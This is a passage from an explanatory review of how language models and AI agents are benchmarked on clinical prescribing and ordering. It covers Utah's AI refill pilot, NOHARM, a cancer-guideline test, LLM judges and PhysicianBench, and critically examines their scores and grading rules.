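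The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. It objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that every refill requires a new check of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without this, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every decision. It added that the system has to ask about side effects and interactions, and must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

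Renewing a drug is a narrower task than choosing one, because a doctor has already picked the drug and dose. The system only has to decide whether to continue the prescription or ask for help, whereas Zhao and colleagues' models had to judge 151 drugs. But many patients in the NHS results needed a change to their existing prescriptions, which supports part of the board's objection. A safe decision also depends on having the right information. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the system should have to consult the patient's existing health record.

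That same month, the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Doctors agreed with most of its recommendations, but high agreement is weak evidence of safety if most requests are routine, because mistakes about the few patients who should stop a drug would barely lower the agreement rate. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The pilot was then still in phase one, and the state had started an independent review.

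Utah expanded its program in October 2026 with three more pilots. One allows Nolla Health's AI to write initial prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Unlike Doctronic's system, Nolla's AI has to choose the drug, but only for acne, which is rarely dangerous.

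## Judging orders by expert ratings and guidelines instead of the record

Suppose a model suggests meropenem for the woman with septic shock, but her doctor gave ceftriaxone. The suggestion is marked wrong if it must match the exact drug in the record. Three specialists might still accept it, because meropenem kills more kinds of bacteria than ceftriaxone and she could die if her first antibiotic fails. But if she is unlikely to carry multidrug-resistant bacteria, the suggestion conflicts with the sepsis guideline.

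In the NHS study, a clinician had to read each of the model's answers to decide whether its proposals were right. Researchers can instead have experts rate every likely order in advance, then score any number of models against the same ratings.

### Rating each possible action

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) judged orders this way in *First, do NOHARM*, using 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. Their benchmark, NOHARM, has ten cases from each of ten specialties, such as cardiology and infectious diseases.

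Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, including tests, drugs, procedures and referrals. Merging duplicates left 4,249 options, about 42 per case. An option can be as specific as nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice a day for five days, so the ratings can cover the dose, which an ATC code leaves out.

Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each option from 1 to 9. In total, 29 physicians gave 12,747 ratings.

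| Rating | Meaning | Effect on the model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | The benefit outweighs the harm | Leaving it out is an omission |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Recommending it lowers the model's restraint score |
| 1 to 3 | The harm outweighs the benefit | Recommending it is a commission |

Errors are more serious when they involve actions rated near either end of the scale. Leaving out an action rated 9 or carrying out one rated 1 could cause severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

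The scoring also allows for alternatives. If the specialists consider ceftriaxone and cefotaxime equally good, a model can recommend either without a penalty. There is no penalty either for choosing an action that includes another one on the list.

Wu and colleagues combine the errors in each case into a safety score, in which a moderate error counts as much as five mild ones and a severe error as much as 25:

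Safety = 1 − (mild errors + 5 × moderate errors + 25 × severe errors) ÷ 25

The score can't fall below zero. A plan with three mild errors and two moderate ones would score 1 − 13 ÷ 25 = 0.48. One severe error or five moderate ones bring the score to zero.

### How often the advice could cause severe harm

The first version of the study tested 31 models, including medical tools that look up references, without worked examples. The table compares the lowest and highest results with those of a program that always recommends only reassurance. The percentages come from the number of cases per severely harmful plan that Wu and colleagues report.

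| | Severe errors in 100 cases | Cases with a severe error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest among the models | 11.8 | about 9% |
| Highest among the models | 40.1 | about 22% |
| Reassurance only | 29 | about 29% |

These figures measure potential harm, since no patient received the advice. Wu and colleagues conclude that doing nothing was more harmful than following any of the models. This is true of the share of cases with a severe error, but not of the total number of severe errors. GPT-4o mini and o4 mini each made about 40, more than the program that did nothing, though their errors were concentrated in fewer patients.

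A revised version from 2026 covers 20 models and four clinical tools, and adds a randomized study of 101 physicians. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranges from 2.9% to 24.6%. The lowest rate is much lower than in the earlier version, but the rate for doing nothing rose to 37%. The researchers must therefore have changed the scoring or the cases, so comparing the two versions doesn't measure progress.

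There is less information about the newest models. Doximity, which sells software to doctors, reports that its own assistant did better on NOHARM than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The company has an interest in this result, and the ranking doesn't show how often advice from any of the three could harm a patient.

### Why most severe errors were omissions

Omissions made up half of the harmful errors and 76.6% of the severe ones in the first version, and more than 80% of the severe errors in the revised version. The best models did better mainly because they left out fewer necessary tests and follow-up visits.

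Part of this pattern comes from the options the benchmark lists. When Wu and colleagues had a program choose actions at random, 63.9% of its severe errors were omissions. The models' share was higher, so they did tend to leave out important actions, but the share would probably be smaller on a benchmark that listed more dangerous options.

A difference in task could explain why this result seems to contradict the emergency department studies, in which older models recommended far too many admissions and scans. In those studies, the models judged a named intervention, as they did with drugs in the study by Zhao and colleagues, while a model giving open advice has to come up with the intervention.

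A model that recommends little can therefore look safer than it is. NOHARM measures restraint as the share of recommended actions that are appropriate rather than uncertain. OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest restraint, at 69.3%, but recommended every highly appropriate action in only 28.2% of cases. LiSA 1.0, a medical tool from AMBOSS, did so in 67.1%.

Wu and colleagues also compared two prompts. In one, they told models to avoid harm and usually give no more than five recommendations. In the other, they told models to maximize benefit and minimize harm. GPT-5, which already recommended sparingly, became safer when it recommended more, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recommended more freely, became less safe.

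A second opinion from a different model made the advice safer. In the best groups of three, one model wrote the advice and two others revised it to reduce harm. The top five groups were on average 8 points safer than the top five single models, and groups with models from different companies tended to do better.

### Physicians, exam scores and model size

Ten internists each answered ten cases from a set of 30. They could search the internet and use medical references, but not AI. On safety, the safest model scored 9.7 points higher than the physicians, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. The average model's plans included all the highly appropriate actions more often than the physicians' plans did, by 15.6 points.

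The physicians were generalists answering questions that other generalists had sent to specialists. The comparison therefore supports using a good model when a primary care doctor is unsure, but not using one to replace the specialist. The models may also have had an advantage because language models proposed the options. A physician who thought of a useful test that wasn't on the list couldn't get credit for it.

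Scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, did not significantly predict safety. Two general tests predicted it somewhat better, with correlations of 0.61 for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.64 for LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Each would account for only about 40% of the variation in safety.

Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted safety. The release-date result doesn't rule out that models are getting safer, because all but one of them came out within about a year. Models released so close together probably also have similar MedQA scores, which would make any relationship between those scores and safety hard to detect.

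The cases are also outpatient questions with little urgency, so a model that did well on them might still choose the wrong hospital orders for the woman with septic shock.

### Following cancer guidelines

A guideline can provide an answer key, so experts don't have to rate every possible action. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) tested nine models on cancer care. The researchers used a language model and ordinary software to turn the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centers, into 1,586 questions. They can repeat the process to make a new test when a guideline changes.

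Another 419 questions come from published case reports of colorectal cancer, which brings the total to 2,005. For these 419, the answer key is the treatment the patient's doctors gave, so this part works much like CliBench.

A program marks the answers by comparing their structure and wording with the answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on the guideline questions, with 37.2% fully correct, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored lowest, with 15.8%. The table shows the main kinds of guideline question.

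| What the question tests | Questions | Best model's score | Solved by no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling several permitted options | 920 | 49.7% | 21.7% |
| Requesting missing information | 348 | 24.1% | 47.4% |
| Requesting evidence to choose a pathway | 69 | 44.8% | 34.8% |
| Choosing the right pathway | 110 | 19.1% | 64.5% |
| Moving to another part of the guideline | 136 | 14.0% | 77.2% |

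The models did best when the patient was already in the right section of the guideline and worst when they had to move the patient to another section, such as from drug treatment to brain tumors for a woman whose breast cancer had spread to her brain.

Of the 2,005 questions, 845 (42.1%) were not fully solved by any model. Zhang and colleagues call this a collective boundary and attribute it mainly to trouble choosing a pathway, the step before reasoning within it. The failure rates support this, but only 176 of the 845 questions belong to the two kinds about changing pathway.

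Case reports account for 278 more. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a model that recommends standard treatment will often differ from the report's. This disagreement is weak evidence of whether the model's treatment is good. Of the guideline questions alone, 35.7% were unsolved.

The models may also have trouble with pathways partly because they request more information too often. Doing so was the correct response to about 84% of the guideline questions, but seven of the nine models did it even more often, choosing to proceed or change pathway in only 5% to 9% of cases. Requesting more information is therefore right for most of the test but wrong whenever the patient should move to another pathway.

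GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each acted too early on about 21% of the guideline questions, compared with 4% to 8% for the other models, although GPT-5.5 had the best scores on both kinds of pathway question. Acting without a necessary test result can be an error of both omission and commission, because the patient misses the test and may get the wrong drug.

### How reliable is the 42% figure?

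Two oncologists checked a sample of the program's marks and agreed with 93.1% of them. A separate pair checked the answer key for 80 of the unsolved questions, and both considered it wrong for only two. But only three of those 80 came from case reports, which make up a third of the unsolved questions.

A small rate of marking errors can also greatly change the number of questions counted as unsolved, because nine models answer each question. One oncologist disagreed with 9% of the "partly correct" marks, and the disagreements were over whether the answer deserved full credit. For 481 of the unsolved questions, all nine answers were marked partly correct. If each answer had an independent 9% chance of deserving full credit, at least one would deserve it on 57% of those questions.

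This calculation probably overstates the problem. The partly correct answers to unsolved questions had an average content score of only 0.09 out of 1, so few of them can have been close to correct. Still, 42.1% is better read as an upper estimate than as a fixed limit of the models. The figure also applies only to answers given in a single step, without tools.

### Language models as judges

Experts take a long time to mark free-text treatment plans, so researchers increasingly use another language model as the judge. *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for patients whose condition changed over several stages of treatment. It has 5,804 English cases from published case reports and 1,275 Chinese cases from hospital records.

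GPT-4 gave DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat 9.36 out of 10 on the English cases. Three clinical experts gave it 9.00 on a sample of 50 English cases. But the model's initial treatment plans had only a 10.95% overlap with the answer key, measured in the same way as the Jaccard score.

The marks cover much more than the orders:

| Part of the mark | Maximum | DeepSeek, from GPT-4 | DeepSeek, from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
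| Comprehensiveness | 2 | 1.96 | 1.90 |
| Professionalism | 4 | 3.59 | 3.50 |
| Authenticity | 3 | 2.81 | 2.60 |
| Safety | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Authenticity mostly covers clear and considerate communication. Safety covers privacy, informed consent and avoiding overtreatment, but not specifically whether a drug or dose could harm the patient. GPT-4 and the experts both gave every model the full mark for safety on the English cases, even a version of Asclepius whose treatment plans had an overlap of only 1.42%. A full mark for safety here is therefore almost no evidence that the orders are safe.

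Overlap has the opposite problem, since it penalizes every extra item and every different choice. Suppose the key has four treatments and a model's plan has 15, including three of the four. Together the lists have 16 different items, so the overlap is 3 ÷ 16 ≈ 19%. A judge could reasonably call the same plan comprehensive, especially if the extra items are monitoring and advice.

GPT-4o wrote the initial treatment plans for the answer key from each patient's diagnosis, test results and complaint, and people then checked them. Low overlap with the key may therefore partly reflect differences from GPT-4o's choices rather than from the doctors' choices.

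These problems may not explain the whole gap. A medical student who had not helped prepare the data answered 100 sampled cases and scored 83% overlap with the answer key on the initial English treatment plans. If that comparison is fair, the models could have matched far more of the key. But 83% is surprisingly high for free-text plans with many acceptable alternatives, and the student may have had a better idea of the expected format than the models did.

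### Does GPT-4 agree with the experts?

Hou and colleagues note that GPT-4 and the experts ranked the models similarly. Both put DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat first, but they often disagreed about the models further down. The correlation between GPT-4's and the experts' total marks for the 21 models on English cases, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.61.

| Model and cases | GPT-4's mark | Experts' mark |
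|---|---|---|
| Apollo2-7B, English | 8.26 | 6.60 |
| MedGemma, English | 5.28 | 7.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reason, English | 5.61 | 7.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reason, Chinese | 9.23 | 7.35 |

GPT-4 rated Apollo2-7B three points higher than MedGemma, while the experts rated it more than a point lower. GPT-4 also scored DeepSeek's reasoning version far higher in Chinese than in English, though the experts saw little difference. Something besides the quality of care, such as answer format, probably affected GPT-4's ratings.

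Such disagreements are common enough that a score from one judge needs checking. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that language model judges often had moderate to strong agreement with experts, but that agreement varied a lot by task. They warn that these judges may prefer longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, or output from related models.

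Different judges may use the scale differently. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which agreement between language models on absolute scores was about 0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Each model was fairly consistent with itself, so averaging the marks from three GPT-4 runs, as Hou and colleagues did, doesn't show that another judge would also give DeepSeek 9.36.

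### Choosing an answer key

The table returns to the order for meropenem.

| Answer key | Result for meropenem | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded decision | Miss | Covers thousands of real patients cheaply | Treats good alternatives as errors |
| Expert ratings | Acceptable | Can distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones | Takes many hours, and experts disagree |
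| Guideline | Conflict | Anyone can check the reason for the mark | May not suit the individual patient |
| Language model's judgement | Depends on the model and prompt | Can mark long plans quickly | May reward style or miss a dangerous order |

Headline figures understate how much experts disagree. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement, but they count ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreement, even when one physician expects mild harm from omitting an option and another expects severe harm. The figure also excludes options that the physicians rated uncertain. The researchers dropped any case that even one specialist rejected, which probably removed some of the hardest disagreements.

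In other studies, two oncologists agreed on 22 of 25 marks in the cancer benchmark, and an attending physician agreed with a resident on 79% of emergency decisions. If three specialists rated meropenem 8, 7 and 4, the average of 6.3 would make the order look doubtful, although two of them would have prescribed it. Reporting all three ratings is more informative.

Guidelines avoid some of this disagreement because a panel has already settled it, but the panel wrote them without seeing the patient. A heart disease guideline might well support each of the four drugs that the NHS model recommended restarting for a very frail patient, even though the clinician considered that advice a failure.

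Researchers could spend less on expert ratings by collecting them only for orders that don't match the record. Experts would then rate the meropenem order but not the dozens of routine blood tests that the model and doctor both ordered. They would also need to check some of the matching orders, because a model that made the same mistake as the doctor would otherwise be scored as correct.

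## Placing the orders in a working record system

In most tests so far, a model writes its orders as text, and a program or a person marks them. In a hospital, orders also have to be entered in the record system. If a doctor writes "start ceftriaxone" in the notes of the woman with septic shock but never enters the prescription, the pharmacy doesn't send the drug and the nurse can't give it. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford benchmarks AI agents in healthcare*, Jonathan Chen, a professor of medicine at Stanford, makes the same distinction between chatbots, which "say things," and AI agents, which "can do things."

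Chen is the senior author of two benchmarks in which agents have to place orders. The first, MedAgentBench (2025), has 300 tasks, most of them single steps such as looking up one lab value or ordering one test. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed about 70% of the tasks.

The second is *PhysicianBench*, which Ruoqi Liu and colleagues at Stanford released in May 2026. It has only 100 tasks, but they average about 27 tool calls each.

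### From a consultation to a task

Like the NOHARM cases, the tasks come from written consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford. The Stanford team started with 185 cases and required each task to involve at least two steps of reasoning and several parts of the record. The final 100 tasks cover 21 specialties. The team changed some of them into other kinds of work, so an agent may, for example, have to answer a patient's message as a specialist.

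The records come from real Stanford patients, but the team altered them to protect the patients' privacy. It invented new names and birth dates, shifted lab values by random amounts, removed some diagnoses and added irrelevant ones. Such changes can make a set of results less consistent than the originals, which is one reason 11 physicians checked every task against its record. Most were internists, but they didn't have to come up with the specialist answers because the specialist in each consultation had already given one.

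### How an agent places an order

The agent works with the record through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that hospital software uses to exchange data. FHIR divides a record into "resources", which are like forms with fixed fields. Lab results and diagnoses each have their own type of resource. A prescription is a MedicationRequest, and an order for a test or a referral to a specialist is a ServiceRequest.

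The agent has 14 tools. Nine search the record, four create new forms (prescriptions, service requests, appointments and messages), and one saves a text file, such as a treatment plan.

An agent would prescribe ceftriaxone for the woman with septic shock by calling the prescription tool and entering her identifier and the drug's name, dose and frequency. To order a lactate test, it would enter her identifier, the test's code and name, the priority and the reason. The server saves the order and returns a copy, and anyone who later searches her record will find it. The agents in AgentEHR, by contrast, could only return a list.

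No pharmacist or laboratory receives these orders. The researchers run each task on its own copy of the server and delete that copy afterwards. The software also lacks the allergy and interaction warnings that a hospital's system would typically show.

The test is zero-shot. A short prompt tells the agent to search before deciding, to use the creation tools for orders and to finish everything in the instructions. The agent gets up to 100 turns.

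### Three kinds of grader

The team divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints, or about seven per task, and marks them in three ways.

To check an order, a program searches the server for the form the agent should have created, ignoring anything that was in the record before the task began. It might look for a prescription for a high-intensity statin with a dose in the right range, so a dose ten times too high would fail.

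Some checkpoints have one right value that an agent can report in many ways. An example is the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. A program calculates the score from the record, a language model finds the score in the agent's text, and the program compares the two.

A language model grades reasoning and written plans against a list of required points and gives a pass, a partial pass or a fail.

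### One patient, six checkpoints

In one task, a 69-year-old woman has adrenal insufficiency, meaning her adrenal glands make too little of the hormone cortisol. She takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day to replace it. She writes that she has fatigue, little appetite, unstable blood pressure and a fast heartbeat. The agent, acting as her endocrinologist, has to decide whether her dose is high enough, deal with her blood pressure and save a plan.

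The project page of *PhysicianBench* lists the six checkpoints and reports that Claude Opus 4.6 passed two. The paper describes four failures, so the model must have passed the other two checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Grader | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause, current dose, lab results and vital signs | Program and language model | Failed |
| Judge whether the dose is adequate and identify the type of disease | Language model | Failed |
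| Propose a new morning and evening dose | Language model | Passed |
| Create a cardiology referral | Program | Failed |
| Say what to do if she doesn't improve | Language model | Passed |
| Write a complete and safe plan | Language model | Failed |

The main error was about the type of adrenal insufficiency. In the primary type, or Addison's disease, the adrenal glands are damaged and usually also stop making aldosterone, a hormone that helps keep blood pressure up. In the secondary type, the signal from the pituitary gland is too weak, but the adrenal glands still make aldosterone. This woman had the secondary type, caused by steroid eye drops and opioids, and her record included a note of this.

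The agent found that note and called it "very informative". It decided that she had Addison's disease, mainly because her renin was high. Renin is an enzyme that normally rises when the body needs more aldosterone, but her aldosterone wasn't low, and she was taking valsartan, a blood pressure drug that can raise renin by itself. The agent recommended fludrocortisone, which acts like aldosterone. She didn't need it, and it could have raised her blood pressure further.

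The failed referral is harder to judge. According to the paper, the agent named an urgent cardiology referral in its plan but never ordered it. But the part of the plan printed in the paper recommends cardiology only if the patient's blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks, and the agent's closing summary has a similar condition. If that is all the agent wrote, it had decided to wait, so there was nothing to order yet. Waiting may have been wrong for a patient with a heart rate of up to 127, but that is a different error from forgetting to place an order, and a program that only checks whether a referral exists can't distinguish the two.

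The referral is also the only order in this task that a program checks for. The judge checks for the new hydrocortisone dose in the written plan, so an agent could pass without changing the prescription.

### How many tasks the agents completed

An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. The Stanford team ran each of 12 models three times on all 100 tasks. The table shows six of the models.

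| Model | Completed in one attempt | Completed in all three | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28.0% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18.0% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18.0% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13.0% | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6.0% | 35.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 6.0% | 3.0% | 30.4 |

The first column is the average over the three runs. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the best model with openly available weights. There were only 100 tasks, and a different set could easily have changed GPT-5.5's score by five points. The small gap between the two Claude models therefore means little, but GPT-5.5's lead is probably real.

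The share of tasks completed in all three runs matters because a hospital would normally run an agent once per patient and couldn't know whether that run had succeeded. GPT-5.5's 46.3% corresponds to 139 successes in 300 runs. The 28 tasks it always completed account for 84 of these, so the other 55 came from tasks it failed at least once. Each of those tasks contributed at most two successes, so there were at least 28 of them. The same model, with the same record and instructions, therefore sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on more than a quarter of the tasks.

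This also limits what a doctor can learn from a successful trial. About 40% of GPT-5.5's successes, and 68% of DeepSeek V4-Pro's, were on tasks that the model failed in another run.

Even three successes in three attempts are fairly weak evidence of reliability. An agent that fails a task one time in five still has about an even chance of completing it three times in a row, so GPT-5.5 might have failed some of its 28 tasks on a fourth attempt.

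Agents were similarly unreliable in *CHI-Bench* (2026), which covers long healthcare workflows with many rules, such as getting an insurer's approval for a treatment. The best of 30 agent set-ups used Claude Opus 4.6 and completed 28.0% of the tasks in one attempt. No set-up succeeded in all three attempts on as many as 20% of the tasks. When agents had to do all the tasks in a single session, the score fell to 3.8%.

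### Prescribing compared with other work

The next table breaks down the single-attempt scores by type of task.

| Type of task | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and interpretation | 13 | 46.2% | 43.6% | 12.8% |
| Medication prescribing | 26 | 41.0% | 28.2% | 14.1% |
| Treatment planning | 27 | 40.7% | 21.0% | 14.8% |
| Workup and risk assessment | 34 | 54.9% | 38.2% | 27.5% |

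Prescribing tasks include starting a new drug, adjusting a regimen and treating an acute problem. Choosing tests is mostly part of workup tasks, such as following up an abnormal lab result. GPT-5.5 did best on workup, and its scores for prescribing and treatment planning were almost the same.

On diagnosis, GPT-5.5 completed 18 of 39 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 17. On treatment planning, GPT-5.5 completed 33 of 81 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 17. Two models can therefore be about equally good at diagnosis but differ widely in treatment planning, although 13 diagnosis tasks are too few to be sure that these two were equal.

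The scores by specialty are even less reliable. GPT-5.5 completed 59.0% of the endocrinology tasks but only 29.2% of the kidney and urinary tract tasks, of which there are just eight.

### What went wrong

The Stanford team sorted the failed checkpoints by type. The table shows the percentage of each model's failures in each category.

| Type of checkpoint | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 12 models |
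|---|---|---|---|
| Finding data | 10.0 | 10.0 | 12.4 |
| Clinical reasoning | 42.5 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| Placing orders | 19.4 | 17.4 | 18.8 |
| Documentation | 28.1 | 22.2 | 18.4 |

They conclude that clinical reasoning is the main bottleneck. The figures show that many failures involve reasoning, but not that agents are worse at it than at placing orders. Each figure is a share of all failures, so it also depends on how many checkpoints test that skill. In the adrenal task, three of the six checkpoints test reasoning and one tests each of the other skills. If the other tasks have a similar mix, reasoning would account for half of the failures even if all four skills were equally hard.

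A closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 found that both rarely reached outright wrong conclusions, so the mistake about Addison's disease isn't typical. Usually the agent had the right general idea but left out a required detail, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were also omissions.

Missing details matter more when an agent acts alone. A doctor who reads "start a statin" can fill in the dose and arrange the follow-up blood test. If nobody reads the plan, the patient may get a prescription without a usable dose, or never have the blood test.

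The most common error with orders was that the model described the right action in the note but never created the form. A referral that exists only in a text file doesn't get the patient an appointment. The next doctor may also read the plan and assume that somebody has already made the referral.

This error might be fairly easy to reduce. Before an agent finishes, software could compare the orders in its plan with those in the record and list any that are missing. But the check would also lead agents to place more of the bad orders in their plans. If an agent had turned the fludrocortisone recommendation into a prescription, the patient could have started taking a drug she didn't need. Because the recommendation was only in a written plan, a doctor still had a chance to notice the mistake.

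Order failures made up 14% to 21% of each model's failures, which the Stanford team takes to mean that the problem is largely independent of a model's ability. But the number of order failures can fall even when their share stays steady. GPT-5.5 had fewer failures than Claude Opus 4.6 in every category, including orders.

GPT-5.5 seems to have done better partly because it followed the patient's record more closely. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a patient was not taking a drug to reduce stomach acid, although the record listed one, pantoprazole. GPT-5.5 more often quoted the actual values and covered every item in a required set of tests. It also searched more, but Kimi-K2.6 made slightly more tool calls than GPT-5.5 and completed only 17.0% of the tasks.

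### How strict the marking is

A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, so the scores probably understate how much of the work was done correctly. With an average of 6.7 checkpoints per task, an agent that had an independent 89% chance of passing each one would complete only about 46% of the tasks. GPT-5.5's pass rate per checkpoint was probably somewhat lower than 89%, because failures tend to occur together. In the adrenal task, for example, the wrong diagnosis also spoiled the written plan.

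The rule is reasonable for an agent that works unsupervised, since a patient who gets the right drug at the wrong dose hasn't received the right treatment. But it's too harsh for an agent that drafts orders for a doctor, because a plan that lacks one follow-up date counts the same as one that treats the wrong disease, even though the doctor could add the date in a few seconds.

The rule also magnifies errors by the language model that acts as judge. If the judge wrongly failed 3% of good answers and marked four checkpoints in each case, as in the adrenal task, a perfect agent would pass only 89% of the tasks in one attempt and 69% in all three. The judge may also be too lenient, which would raise scores. The Stanford team doesn't report how often physicians agreed with the judge.

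Unneeded orders may more easily go unpenalized. The program checks for the orders an agent should have placed, and the judge can fail an unsafe plan, but the published description mentions no penalty for ordering ten harmless but useless blood tests. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that such benchmarks should measure resource use and the safety of the process as well as the final output.

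The largest gap, as in CliBench, is the lack of a physician's score. The 11 physicians reviewed the tasks, but none had to complete them with the same tools and be scored by the same graders. A busy specialist might easily omit one of seven required points or postpone a referral that the answer key requires immediately.

### Models released since May 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have released several stronger models since then, but nobody seems to have published PhysicianBench scores for them. The project's leaderboard lists the same 12 models as the paper. GPT-5.5's 46.3%, from spring 2026, is therefore probably well below what the best agents can now do.

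The closest new evidence is OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra on tasks from doctors' electronic inboxes. The agent clicks and types on the screen instead of filling in FHIR forms. According to Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reviewers rated it clinically safe on 99% of 325 tasks, and physicians called it very or extremely helpful in 93% of 646 assessments.

Those figures aren't comparable to 46.3%, because a response can be safe and helpful without being complete. In an example Pennic describes, the agent read a child's fracture notes and weight records, then drafted ibuprofen instructions for the caregiver. It left the message unsent and the chart notes unsigned for a clinician to check. On PhysicianBench, an agent that left a required order out of the record would fail the task, but a reviewer might well consider the same draft safe.

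The results also come from the company that sells the agent. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) explains that organizations can set which actions need approval and keep a log of what the agent does. If approval is required, a missing detail would mean some lost time for a doctor, provided the doctor noticed it.

Chen's group at Stanford is also moving to tests in which agents work on screen. HealthRex's *SimEHR* is a simulated record system where agents read notes, check results and place orders with a mouse and keyboard, as doctors do. An agent working on screen can fill in an order correctly but leave it as an unsigned draft, which can't happen when a single tool call creates the order. The group has released the software with a demonstration task and plans a version of PhysicianBench that runs in it.
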